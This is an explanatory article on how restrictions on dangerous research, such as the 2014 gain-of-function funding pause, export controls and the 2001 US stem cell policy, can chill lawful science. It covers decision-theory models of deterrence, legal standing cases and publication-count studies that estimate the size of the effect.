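# Chilling effects of regulating research: how restrictions on dangerous technologies change what scientists study and publish

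## What a chilling effect on research is, and how it could be measured

Governments, funders and companies restrict some research because its results, materials or methods could help someone do harm. They decline to pay for certain experiments on viruses, require a license to send technical knowledge abroad, and prosecute people who break into computer systems. Such rules can also discourage research that remains lawful, which is usually called a chilling effect. Arguments about chilling effects recur in virology, cryptography, computer security and, lately, research on AI safety. They are hard to settle because they concern research that nobody did.

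Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes a 2017 dispute between Seema Lakdawala, an influenza virologist, and the University of Pittsburgh, where she then worked. Her laboratory had received bird flu viruses weakened to make them safer for laboratory use. The university's biosafety officers insisted that the viruses were select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on a US government list. Possessing, using or transferring select agents requires registration and background checks. The officers brought the police to confiscate the viruses, the FBI telephoned, and Lakdawala hired a lawyer. By her account, the university eventually acknowledged that the viruses were not dangerous. The university says that it followed all appropriate protocols and consulted federal regulators. Lakdawala now holds back from experiments that might cause the same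 trouble. "I don't need to hire a lawyer or have the FBI call me," she said. Another scientist, who had spent more than a year in a government review of a coronavirus proposal, told Undark that people doing such work "have no idea what's allowed and what's not."

A chilling effect occurs when a rule, or the way officials enforce it, deters research that the rule does not forbid. If Lakdawala is right, for example, the select agent list did not cover her viruses, and the deterrent was the conduct of people who thought it did.

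### Four explanations for missing papers

Research can also shrink after a new rule for reasons that have nothing to do with a chill.

The plainest effect is the direct one, the intended loss of research that a rule forbids or bars from funding. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for certain gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, such as easier transmission. The pause applied to influenza and to the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS. The public radio station WFDD reported that officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, counted about 18 grants, contracts and planned projects covered by the pause. One belonged to Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, who was altering the MERS virus so that it would sicken mice, which he could then use to test vaccines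 and drugs. The pause extended to experiments that might make the viruses more dangerous in any mammal, so Baric stopped. Two months later the NIH let all five MERS mouse studies resume, along with two flu studies, according to KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). Direct effects like these are fairly easy to count because the funder's files record them.

Compliance cost is the time, money and staff that researchers spend complying with a rule on work that goes ahead. A laboratory that spends a fifth of its hours on forms and inspections will publish less, even if it abandons no projects. Displacement is the movement of research to another topic, method, funder, institution or country instead of its stopping.

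One proposal shows how hard these are to tell apart from outside. Benjamin Mueller and Sheryl Gay Stolberg described it in a 2023 *New York Times* report, reprinted by the NZ Herald. In 2018 Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University asked the NIH to fund a study of H7N9, a bird flu strain that had killed 40 percent of the patients it infected. He had seen the virus pick up mutations as it jumped between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people, and he wanted to build viruses with those mutations to learn whether they helped it spread. A panel of scientists recommended the study for funding. A special government committee then asked about training, equipment and worker screening. Sutton said the committee reported in February 2020 that it was satisfied apart from a few clarifications. That summer his contact at the NIH told him by phone that the agency would not fund the ferret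 work, and mentioned the controversy in the news. In September 2021 the agency funded a less risky version, which put the mutations in a weakened virus and used a petri dish instead of ferrets. Sutton has since stopped proposing gain-of-function experiments.

Suppose the number of papers on how bird flu spreads between ferrets is half what it was before the review committee existed. The fall could be a direct effect, if the government turned down the studies it had set up the committee to catch. It could be a compliance cost, since Sutton's proposal spent about two years in review. It could be displacement, since his petri-dish work would appear under other keywords and the count would miss it. Or it could be a chill, since scientists who feared long reviews shelved proposals that might trigger one, which is partly why the committee had vetted only three projects by 2023. The cause matters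 because faster reviews would cut the compliance cost and clearer wording might relieve the chill, but neither would bring back a study that the government meant to stop.

These categories overlap. The hours Sutton spent on review are a compliance cost, but the experiments he no longer proposes because he expects more such hours are part of the chilling effect. A 2018 framework for judging biosecurity policies, available from the Pandora Report (2024), instead separates direct costs, the indirect effects that result from them, and the downstream consequences for US biodefense. This framework fits scientists who drop research because of paperwork better than those who drop it because they fear the FBI.

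It is also hard to separate a rule's direct effect from its chilling effect when the rule's scope is unclear. The 2014 pause applied to projects that "reasonably may be anticipated" to enhance the three viruses, according to the wording published by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. But researchers cannot always predict whether an experiment will make a pathogen more or less virulent, as CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out. The White House also asked scientists with work already under way to stop voluntarily, which left many unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Ron Fouchier, the Dutch virologist whose bird flu experiments had started the controversy, asked the government to define the experiments of concern more clearly so that he could continue the others.

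Something similar happened after May 2025, when an executive order barred federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Before there was guidance on what the order covered, the NIH (2026) sent its own scientists a memo telling them to look for work that might fall under it and for safe ways to halt that work. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025), in a letter written for 40 organizations, protested that stop-work orders had been applied to tuberculosis experiments that had been standard practice for more than 40 years. Whether those losses were direct effects or overreach depends on what the order meant, which was in dispute.

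A chilling effect, as defined here, is not necessarily harmful on balance. Some scientists thought Sutton's original ferret study was too dangerous for what it could teach, because viruses behave differently in ferrets and in people. People who hold that view would welcome an end to such proposals, whether or not the experiments are prohibited. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and long-standing critic of these experiments, told the *Times* that he could not complain when what he saw as legitimate political criticism influenced the funding agencies.

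### What the rules restrict, and how

Many of the rules concern dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In export law, the term is older and narrower, and covers things with both civilian and military applications. Norway classes the scanning electron microscope, which materials laboratories all over the world own, as dual use because it can help in studying the aluminum alloys in centrifuges that enrich nuclear material. Håvard Rustad Markussen complains in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* that the label has become increasingly arbitrary, since on some arguments all research is dual use. US biosecurity policy tried to avoid this problem with a smaller category, dual-use research of concern, limited to certain pathogens and certain types of experiment. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern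 in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains that the policies then in force sought oversight of such work but did not prohibit it or its publication. If research disappeared under those policies, the loss could therefore hardly count as their direct effect.

The main kinds of restriction are these:

- Funding conditions withhold money from specified work; under a US policy of July 2026, researchers, institutions and agencies must all attest that a project falls outside the prohibited categories before it can proceed, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.
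- Limits on access to materials, such as the select agent rules, decide who may hold a pathogen and under what conditions.
- Secrecy and export rules restrict the movement of knowledge, through classification, secrecy orders on patent applications, and licenses for sharing listed technology with foreigners.
- Criminal and copyright law punish particular acts, such as entering a computer without authorization or breaking the digital lock on a piece of software.
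- Private contracts, above all the terms of service of websites and software, let a company forbid its users to test or study the product.

These differ in whom they bind. A funding condition has little effect on a laboratory with private money, whereas a criminal statute applies to everyone. They also combine, as in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Academics wanted to test whether employment websites discriminate by race and gender, which required giving the sites false information in breach of their terms of service. The researchers argued that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, might make this a crime, and that the threat chilled their freedom of speech. The judge held that the Act does not criminalize a mere breach of terms on a consumer website, as Reason reported, and so did not decide the constitutional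 question. On that reading the Act had never forbidden the study, but the researchers had to sue to find out.

### Direction and openness

Restrictions can change what scientists study (the direction of research) or what they share and with whom (its openness). Sutton's switch from ferrets to petri dishes was a change of direction. The dispute over Fouchier's experiments was at first about openness, because the experiments were already finished and the question was whether the papers should appear in full. A US advisory board first recommended leaving out some details, then voted in 2012 in favor of publishing them.

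Research can become less open without shrinking in volume. In December 2019 Norwegian police arrested a professor who had given four Iranian doctoral candidates access to a scanning electron microscope without an export license. A district court sentenced him to eight months in prison. A higher court acquitted him because basic research and publicly available knowledge need no license, but by then the four-year case had ended his career. Markussen reports that Norwegian research institutions kept tightening their controls despite the acquittal. In Denmark, a deputy rector of the Technical University said it had cancelled collaborations partly for fear of spying and partly because they might breach export rules. The research may well have continued with other partners. The NZ Herald article reports that administrators in the United States asked one virus expert to take his name off a study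 with colleagues in China. Counting papers would not reveal that request, because the study would still be included.

### Estimating research that did not happen

To measure a chilling effect, researchers need to know how much lawful work would have taken place without the rule. They can't observe this, so they have to estimate it from a comparison. A field's own past is a poor comparison because fields grow and shrink for many reasons. Covid-19, for example, brought the NIH a surge of virology proposals while the political climate for risky virology was getting worse.

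The standard improvement is difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Take two invented fields, with the number of papers each published in the year before a rule and in a year some time after it:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field under the rule | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Comparison field | 100 | 140 | +40 |

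If, without the rule, the regulated field would have grown as the comparison field did, it would have reached 140 papers. It grew by 10 papers instead of 40, so the estimated effect of the rule is 10 − 40 = −30 papers. Comparing the field only with its own past would miss this shortfall, because the field still grew.

This estimate is right only if the two fields would have changed by the same amount without the rule, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the fields moved together in earlier years, which makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it. Displacement can also make the estimated loss too large, because scientists who leave the regulated field may add papers to the comparison field. Suppose that 10 of the comparison field's 40 extra papers came from scientists who left because of the rule. Without the rule, both fields would have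 grown by 30, to 130 papers. The regulated field therefore lost 20 papers, and science as a whole lost only 10, since the other 10 were published in the comparison field. Researchers using this method would estimate a loss of 30.

It also doesn't explain the shortfall. To separate a chill from a direct effect, the affected group has to consist of work that the rule allows but that is similar enough to forbidden work for people to worry. For the 2014 pause, that group might be seasonal influenza research. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University told Undark that all his laboratory work on seasonal flu viruses had stopped, although he was not proposing to create a new virus. This method needs a rule with fairly clear limits, so it is hardest to use on the vaguest rules, which one would expect to deter the most research. One example is the 2026 policy, which replaced a limited list of regulated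 pathogens with a test based on the potential consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Even Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, thinks that agencies could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

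These comparisons usually use publication counts, which cover whole fields over many years and do not depend on anyone's memory or candor. But publication counts are slow to show an effect. Sutton submitted his proposal in 2018 and got money for the substitute in 2021, so any effect on publications would appear even later. The counts also depend on sorting papers correctly. Most gain-of-function research does not involve infectious microbes, according to the 2026 paper *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, so a search for the phrase would mostly find work that pathogen policies were never meant to cover.

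Surveys can show why people dropped an idea and which ideas they never wrote down, which a count cannot. But they can miss some of the people a rule affected. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* reports a survey of life scientists in which one question went only to respondents who were currently conducting or managing research. Anyone the rules had driven out of research altogether could not have answered it. Respondents who dislike a rule also have some reason to blame it for projects they would have dropped anyway.

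Interviews and case histories can show the order of events, and sometimes even identify the phone call after which a project changed, but they can't show how common such events are. Nearly two dozen virologists told the *Times* about a retreat from sensitive experiments, but that figure doesn't show how many of their colleagues had carried on as before. Even a detailed case can leave the cause unclear. Sutton says the NIH turned him down because it was uncomfortable with the controversy. Emily Erbelding, an NIH official, said that the proposal had needed additional reviews and that his revised version had arrived near the busy end of the fiscal year.

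## Why a rule can deter research that it allows

Lawyers discussed chilling effects long before virologists did. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court considered an Alabama libel law that required critics of public officials to guarantee the truth of what they said. Justice William Brennan wrote that critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and hold back even true criticism, because they might fail to prove it in court or might fear the expense of trying.

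The legal theorist Frederick Schauer built a general argument on this worry in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Jonathon Penney, in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), says it is still the leading account but finds it narrow and short of evidence.

Schauer argued that courts will punish some people who have done nothing unlawful, because courts sometimes misread a law or get the facts wrong. People know this, so even someone who is sure that an act is lawful must, if rational, allow for a court deciding otherwise, and even a successful defense costs money. Punishment here includes fines, prison, damages and the loss of a government benefit, which for a scientist might be a grant. If the fear of punishment and legal costs outweighs what a person hopes to gain, the person does not act, and society loses something that the law was not meant to stop. Schauer distinguished this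 loss from "benign deterrence", in which the law discourages the conduct it is aimed at.

### The choice as an inequality

Schauer regarded chilling effect theory as a branch of decision theory, the study of how rational people choose when they are unsure what will happen. The researcher's choice then comes down to an inequality. A project goes ahead only if

V > pK + c

where V is the project's value to the researcher, p is the chance of a penalty, K is what the penalty would cost, and c is the cost of complying with the rule. The product pK is the expected cost of punishment. For a lawful project, p is the chance that someone will punish the researcher by mistake.

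A lawful, harmless project might be worth 10 to its author and 100 to society as a whole. Compliance is free, but the author sees a 5% chance of being penalized 300 by mistake. The expected penalty is 15, which is more than the project is worth to her, so she drops it and society loses 100. If the government rewrites the rule more clearly and the chance of a mistaken penalty falls to 1%, the expected penalty falls to 3 and she goes ahead. The rule deters her only if she thinks the chance is above about 3.3% (10 ÷ 300).

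She weighs only her own tenth of the project's value of 100 against all of the legal risk, so a fairly small fear can deprive society of a lot. Compliance costs further reduce what she stands to gain. If forms and inspections cost her 8, then even under the clearer rule her total is 3 + 8 = 11, which is more than her share of 10, and she drops the project after all.

The example understates the deterrent because it assumes that a penalty follows only from a finding of guilt. The Norwegian professor who let Iranian students use an electron microscope won his case on appeal, but the case still ended his career. Suppose that the clearer rule leaves a 1% chance of losing 300 to a conviction and a 10% chance of losing 80 to an investigation. The expected loss is then 3 + 8 = 11, which is again too much. Clearer wording does little for researchers if officials open investigations as often as before.

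The model also assumes that a 5% chance of losing 300 deters a researcher exactly as much as a certain loss of 15. Someone with only one career to lose may well fear the gamble more than the certain loss. The calculation also needs a value for p, which is hard to guess under a vague rule such as the 2026 US pathogen policy.

### Vague rules can also deter too little

Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, questioned the usual assumption in the economics of law that people know exactly how much care the law requires. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, set out the mathematics and found that uncertainty about a vague rule can make people either too careful or not careful enough.

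In their model, a person chooses a level of risk, x, to impose on others. That choice brings the person a benefit B(x) and costs other people L(x). A court will hold the person liable if x turns out to be above the legal limit, but nobody knows where the limit lies until after the choice. Write q(x) for the chance that a given choice is over the limit. If those who exceed it must pay for all the harm, the person expects to gain

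B(x) − q(x)L(x).

The best level of risk for society is the one at which a little more would add as much harm as benefit. At that point, the person's gain from taking slightly more risk is

(1 − q)L′ − q′L

where L′ and q′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with x. The first term is a temptation to take too much risk, since there is a chance of 1 − q that the person will escape liability and leave the extra harm to others. The second term works in the opposite direction. A small step back from the line lowers the chance of having to pay anything at all, and this is worth most when the bill would be large. If the second term is the bigger, people are more careful than society would want.

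A hypothetical laboratory illustrates both results. It can run one of three versions of an experiment, and the last two columns show its expected gain from each, after damages, under two patterns of enforcement.

| Version | Benefit to the laboratory | Harm to others | Benefit minus harm | Gain if the chances of liability are 10%, 60% and 90% | Gain if they are 0%, 10% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
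| Cautious | 16 | 8 | 8 | 15.2 | 16 |
| Moderate | 20 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| Bold | 24 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 21 |

The moderate version is best for society as a whole, but the laboratory doesn't choose it in either case. Under strict enforcement, it chooses the cautious version, which has a 10% chance of liability compared with 60% for the moderate one. Under lax enforcement, it chooses the bold version and will probably avoid liability. A single vague rule could therefore make a closely watched university too cautious while a laboratory that inspectors rarely visit takes too many risks.

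How far people stay from a legal limit depends heavily on the penalty for a slight violation. Calfee and Craswell also considered a rule under which violators pay only for the harm beyond what the legal limit would have allowed. Someone barely over the limit then owes almost nothing, so people have no incentive to stay well below it, and they err only by taking too much risk. Penalties for researchers, such as a criminal record or the loss of federal funding, are often severe even for a slight violation.

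In the same analysis, Calfee and Craswell found that the traditional formula for raising penalties when offenders often escape them is right only in special cases. Under that formula, if violators have a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the penalty should be ten times the harm. Where people already overcomply, the right multiplier is smaller than that and may even be below one. A government that threatens harsher punishment to make up for weak enforcement of a vague research rule may mostly frighten people who were not going to break it.

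### Universities, funders and journals

Researchers rarely decide alone whether a study is done and published. A university has to approve the laboratory work, a funder has to pay for it and a journal has to accept the paper. Each can face legal trouble, bad publicity or an angry legislature, and each gains less from a discovery than the scientist does.

Under the clearer rule, with an expected penalty of 3, the author would go ahead with the project worth 10 to them. A university that would bear the same penalty but values the project at only 2 would refuse it. Each of these bodies can stop the work on its own, so it goes ahead only if the most cautious of them agrees. The University of Pittsburgh's dispute with Seema Lakdawala over weakened bird flu viruses fits this pattern, since a university officer may be held responsible for allowing forbidden work but loses little by blocking permitted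 work.

Large organizations dislike legal uncertainty for another reason. Baker and Raskolnikov point out in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that uncertainty raises the chance that a regulator will reject a given effort to comply. It also raises the chance that the effort will far exceed the requirement, but that brings no benefit. They offer this asymmetry as an explanation of why large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards, and will even accept less favorable rules if they are clear. A university might likewise prefer a blanket ban on a type of experiment to case-by-case judgment, though its scientists would be worse off.

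Journals are a partial exception. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) note in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* that publishers profit from publication and scientists need it for their careers, so voluntary self-regulation will sometimes let dangerous papers through. In 2005, a US advisory board reviewed a paper in *Science* on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and unanimously favored publication. The journal's editor-in-chief, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it. The model would predict this answer too, because Kennedy stood to gain a prominent paper and the board, which could only advise, could not penalize him.

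### Chilling as conformity

Penney objects that people seldom reason the way Schauer supposed. He cites psychology experiments which found that people often do not weigh costs against benefits, and research which found that they rarely know what the law is. He also quotes a review of many studies that described the deterrent effect of criminal punishment as "modest to negligible". If the threat of prison has so little influence on people who are thinking of breaking the law, it seems odd that it would strongly influence people who are obeying the law.

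Penney proposes that a chill is mainly a form of social conformity. When people are unsure how to behave, they follow what they take to be the norm, so a chill changes what they say and do as well as silencing them. On this account, a young virologist might avoid ferret experiments because respected colleagues have stopped proposing them, even if she has not read the policy or estimated the odds of a penalty. She might then take up a topic that nobody will question, which would look like displacement in a count of publications.

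His theory also predicts that more personal threats have a stronger chilling effect, so a general statute would deter less than a letter addressed to one scientist. Lakdawala's caution after the FBI telephoned her fits this prediction well, but it also fits Schauer's account, since a call from the FBI would raise anyone's estimate of p.

The two accounts differ more sharply over remedies. Clearer wording should bring some researchers back fairly soon if they are weighing the legal risks. If they are conforming to what their colleagues do, rewording the rule may change little until prominent scientists resume the work and others see that nothing happens to them. But Penney's evidence on deterrence comes largely from studies of ordinary offenders, and may not apply to universities, which employ lawyers and compliance officers to know the rules and weigh the risks. Quite possibly, administrators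 weigh the risks and scientists conform to what the administrators have made normal.

### Doubts about the evidence, and who may sue

Both explanations presuppose that a chill exists. *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect* (Kendrick, 2013) examines how courts use the idea of a chilling effect in free speech law. American courts excuse some false and defamatory statements made in good faith, for example, on the theory that punishing all of them would frighten people out of making true ones. To test that theory, a judge would have to know what people would have said under a different rule. To choose a remedy, the judge would also have to predict how much speech each possible rule would restore. Kendrick calls these "intractable empirical difficulties". She does not deny that laws chill speech, and she thinks free speech law should take the danger into account, but she objects that courts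 draw precise legal distinctions from what is mostly guesswork and so apply the idea inconsistently.

This criticism also applies to research. Anyone can use the inequality to predict a chill by assuming a large enough p, and few people can check the assumption. The criticism also applies to remedies such as a safe harbor, which is a promise not to punish researchers who meet stated conditions. Someone who proposes one has to guess how many researchers would trust it.

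Since Kendrick wrote, the evidence that chilling effects exist has grown. Penney lists studies that found changes in Wikipedia use and Google searches after the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In a survey published that year, 28% of the American writers who responded said they had cut back on or avoided certain online activities because they feared surveillance. But this research is about reading and writing under surveillance, so it is little help in estimating how many experiments a funding rule or an export license would deter.

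Courts face the narrower question of whether a person who feels a chill may sue over it. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). After the Detroit riots of 1967, the US Army collected information on civilian political activity, much of it from newspapers and public meetings, and stored it in a computer data bank. A group of citizens sued, claiming that the system's existence discouraged them from using their right to free speech. By five votes to four, the Court held that a "subjective" chill is not enough on its own. Plaintiffs must show specific present harm or a threat of specific future harm. The plaintiffs' own lawyer had weakened their case by telling the trial judge that they were not "cowed and chilled" themselves but spoke for millions of less courageous Americans.

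The decision settled who could bring a case, and the majority expressed no view on whether the Army's program was proper. It also left open the possibility that people directly governed by a rule could sue. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted the plaintiffs with state employees who had to swear a vaguely worded loyalty oath to keep their jobs, and who could avoid risk only by limiting themselves to conduct that was "unquestionably safe". A scientist who must certify under a vague policy that her work is permitted seems closer to those employees than to the plaintiffs.

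In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the question again in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* and this time ruled unanimously for the plaintiff. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women, demanding information that would identify many of its donors. He argued that the subpoena harmed no one until a state court enforced it. The justices concluded that the injury began when he made the demand, because donors would reasonably hesitate from then on. They distinguished *Laird* because the attorney general had singled out this group and threatened it with sanctions.

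Even so, a researcher would find it hard to predict whether a court would hear her case. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, finds that the Supreme Court has never set a test for when a chill is enough to sue over or to make a law unconstitutional. It also finds that courts have very rarely struck down a law for chilling anything other than speech. That would leave a scientist who gives up an experiment in a weaker position than one who withholds a paper. But a failed lawsuit is poor evidence that no chill occurred, because *Laird* would bar suits by some people who really had stopped speaking.

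### When deterrence is worth having

Schauer wrote about speech, which he thought had a "transcendent value", and it is reasonable to tolerate some harmful speech to protect the rest. With dangerous research, a mistake may do much more harm. Evans and colleagues cite an estimate that if a bird flu virus that spread between people were as deadly as the natural virus, a pandemic could kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. The viruses made in the ferret experiments were less deadly than the natural virus, at least to ferrets.

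Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills 20 million people, the low end of that range. The expected toll is 20 deaths. The scientist bears only a tiny share of that risk, but she would get the paper and the promotion. Without some rule or penalty, she has little selfish reason to consider other people's lives, and may run experiments she would refuse if she bore the whole risk. Economists call this an externality, and it is the usual argument for making polluters pay. Scientists may also misjudge the danger in good faith. Evans and colleagues point out that the risk of misuse often depends on national security issues outside a scientist's expertise, and sometimes on classified information.

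A penalty equal to the expected harm would make researchers count that harm as their own, but a rule based only on harm will still stop some research that is worth its risks. Such a penalty works in Calfee and Craswell's model because the person who takes the risk also receives the whole benefit. In research, most of the benefit goes to others. If the project worth 10 to its author and 100 to society also carries an expected harm of 20, society still comes out 80 ahead, but the author would drop the project because the penalty of 20 exceeds the gain of 10. Society therefore has a reason to subsidize researchers for the benefit they create for others, as well as a reason to deter them because of the danger.

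The same accounting applies to research that a rule permits. Officials cannot list every dangerous experiment in advance, so some will remain lawful, and a chilling effect may deter them. If a vague policy deters nine harmless projects, each worth 5 to society, and one lawful project that would have done a net harm of 100, society loses 45 in benefits and avoids 100 in harm, a net gain of 55. If the tenth project had also been harmless and worth 5, society would have lost 50.

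Whether a real chill is justified therefore depends on which projects it stops, and fear stops projects for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous they are. Researchers drop out when they have little to gain personally or are unusually afraid of punishment. Officials could choose better by reviewing projects one at a time. Evans and colleagues accept that governments may sometimes censor dual-use research, but they warn against leaving that judgment to an agency's own weighing of harms and benefits. They want outside oversight of whoever decides, because repressive governments also justify censorship by pointing to the dangers of what they suppress.

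## Natural experiments with research funding: embryonic stem cells and firearms

Researchers need data as well as theory to estimate the size of a chilling effect. They can get it when a government suddenly changes the rules for one field and leaves a similar field alone. Economists call this a natural experiment. The US government created one in 2001 when it changed the rules for research on human embryonic stem cells. It had made a similar but less clear-cut change to research on gun violence in 1996.

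### The stem cell policy of August 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into nearly any cell in the body, and scientists hope to use them to treat illnesses such as diabetes and Parkinson's disease. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The embryos usually come from fertility treatment, and extracting the cells destroys them, which many people who oppose abortion consider wrong. Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos since 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* (2013). In August 2000, under President Clinton, the NIH decided it could fund work on cells that others had already extracted, and it invited proposals. It had not made any grants when George W. Bush became president and put the proposals on hold.

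Bush announced a compromise on August 9, 2001. Federal agencies could fund research on existing cell lines but could not pay anyone to create or study new ones. A line is a population of cells from one embryo that keeps dividing in the laboratory. In the end, only 21 lines qualified. Private donors, companies and states could still fund any of this research, but a laboratory that used their money for new lines had to keep that work physically separate from its federal projects. Some institutions built duplicate laboratories to comply.

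The announcement surprised the press and many scientists, and it disappointed campaigners on both sides. The surprise is useful to economists because if scientists had expected the policy, they would have changed their plans in advance, and the years before it would not show how they behaved without it. The surprise was only partial, though, because scientists had been unsure since the 2000 election whether Bush would fund the research at all. The policy also applied to one small field built on a few recent discoveries, so later work was fairly easy to trace.

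### The fall and recovery of American research

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) started from 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells that an NIH report had listed as seminal two months before the policy. Anyone continuing that research would almost have to cite at least one of them, so the number of new papers citing them each year roughly measures follow-on work.

For comparison, they took 51 important papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of silencing genes. RNAi research also grew rapidly after an American breakthrough in 1998, and biologists considered it about as important as stem cell research, but no new funding rule affected it. Few stem cell scientists could have moved into RNAi when the rules changed, because the methods are so different that laboratories did not use both.

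Furman and colleagues then compared the gap between American and foreign papers in stem cells with the same gap in RNAi. Suppose, for example, that American and foreign scientists once published equal numbers of follow-on papers in each field. A few years later the numbers are still equal in RNAi, but in stem cells Americans publish 120 papers a year and foreigners 200. If stem cells had followed the RNAi pattern, Americans would also have published 200, so the estimated shortfall is 40 percent.

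They repeated the calculation with two other comparison groups. One was made up of papers that had appeared next to the 16 stem cell papers in the same journals, and the other of seminal papers on adult and animal stem cells, which the policy did not restrict. These are the estimated changes in American follow-on work:

| Period | Compared with RNAi | Compared with neighboring papers | Compared with other stem cells |
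|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −51% | −37% | −28% (could be chance) |
| 2002–2003 | −59% | −46% | −36% |
| 2004–2007 | −29% | −23% | +5% (could be chance) |

In the main comparison, with RNAi, American output was lowest in 2003, at 40 percent of the expected level. It then recovered, and by 2007 the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. Furman and colleagues estimate the shortfall over the whole period at 35 to 40 percent.

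Follow-on work from the 25 top-ranked US universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then returned almost to the expected level. At other US institutions, it fell in 2001 and had only partly recovered by 2007. Their average shortfall was about 46 percent, compared with 33 percent at the top universities. The number of papers written only by Americans fell most, while the number written by Americans with foreign co-authors fell only in 2001.

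Harvard is an example of a rich university that adapted. It began seeking private donors soon after the announcement, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it by 2006. Several of its professors kept separate laboratories for work that federal money could not support. State governments also helped, but only after the recovery had begun. New Jersey was the first to award research money, in December 2005.

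### A second study, with a different headline

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted publications directly and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. US scientists contributed to 34 percent of them, the same as their share of RNAi papers and slightly more than their 29 percent share of other stem cell papers since 1999.

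They also sorted other countries by their rules. In the 34 countries with flexible policies, such as Britain, Israel, South Korea and Singapore, publications grew early and quickly. They produced 54 percent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 43 percent of those on other stem cells. Ten countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, had tighter limits and often banned the work. These ten produced 11 percent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells and 28 percent of those on other stem cells. Bans seem to have held research back much more than the American refusal to pay for some of it.

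The two studies agree more than their abstracts suggest. Both found that American research lagged in the early 2000s and then caught up, and that foreign partners helped. Vakili and colleagues found that American stem cell scientists worked with co-authors from flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with those from restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

The two studies differ over the total mainly because they measured different things. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe early shortfall would barely change a total of 1,847. Furman and colleagues had many more papers from those years because they counted any paper that cited the core work, including some that only mentioned it. Their count stopped in 2007, while Vakili and colleagues continued theirs until 2010. Judging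 by both studies, the policy probably delayed American research by a few years and moved some of it to other institutions.

The early fall is probably smaller than the RNAi comparison suggests. Furman and colleagues measured American work against foreign work, but the policy may have encouraged foreign scientists. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. If 50 of the 200 foreign papers in the invented example existed only because of the policy, the 120 American papers should be compared with 150, which makes the shortfall 20 percent instead of 40. The two fields may also have been on different trends before the policy. The same method shows an American shortfall of more than a third in 1999, before there was any policy, although so few papers existed then that this could easily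 be chance.

### Did the policy chill research or just withhold money?

The policy's direct effect was to deny federal funding for new cell lines. A chilling effect would be the loss of research that was still eligible for federal money or that private donors were willing to fund. Neither study separates papers by the cell lines they used, so the evidence on whether the policy had a chilling effect is indirect.

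Most of the evidence points to money rather than fear of regulators. The institutions that recovered fastest were those that could raise private funds and afford a second laboratory. Interviews by Furman and colleagues also suggested that the limits hurt most where scientists depended most on federal grants. Rich universities may also fear regulators less because they have better lawyers, but nobody had threatened stem cell researchers with anything worse than losing a grant. The policy most directly targeted the creation of new stem cell lines. Vakili and colleagues report that Moon and Cho (2014) found that American work of this kind fell by about 6 percent relative to other American research on these cells.

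Researchers might also have avoided the approved lines for a scientific reason, because mouse cells had contaminated most of them and made them of little use for developing treatments. A scientist who turned down federal money for that reason was not responding to a chilling effect, even though the money was available and the work was allowed.

The fall in 2001 is harder to attribute to withheld money, because Bush did not announce the policy until August and the government had never given grants for this work. Furman and colleagues blame uncertainty after the election, and they concede that uncertainty, more than the policy itself, may have discouraged research for the next few years too. That would be close to a chilling effect, since scientists would have been reacting to a rule that did not yet exist. But this explanation depends on their assumption that a paper appears six months to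 a year after a project begins. If projects took two years, most of the papers published in 2001 came from work that started before the election, and the fall must have had another cause.

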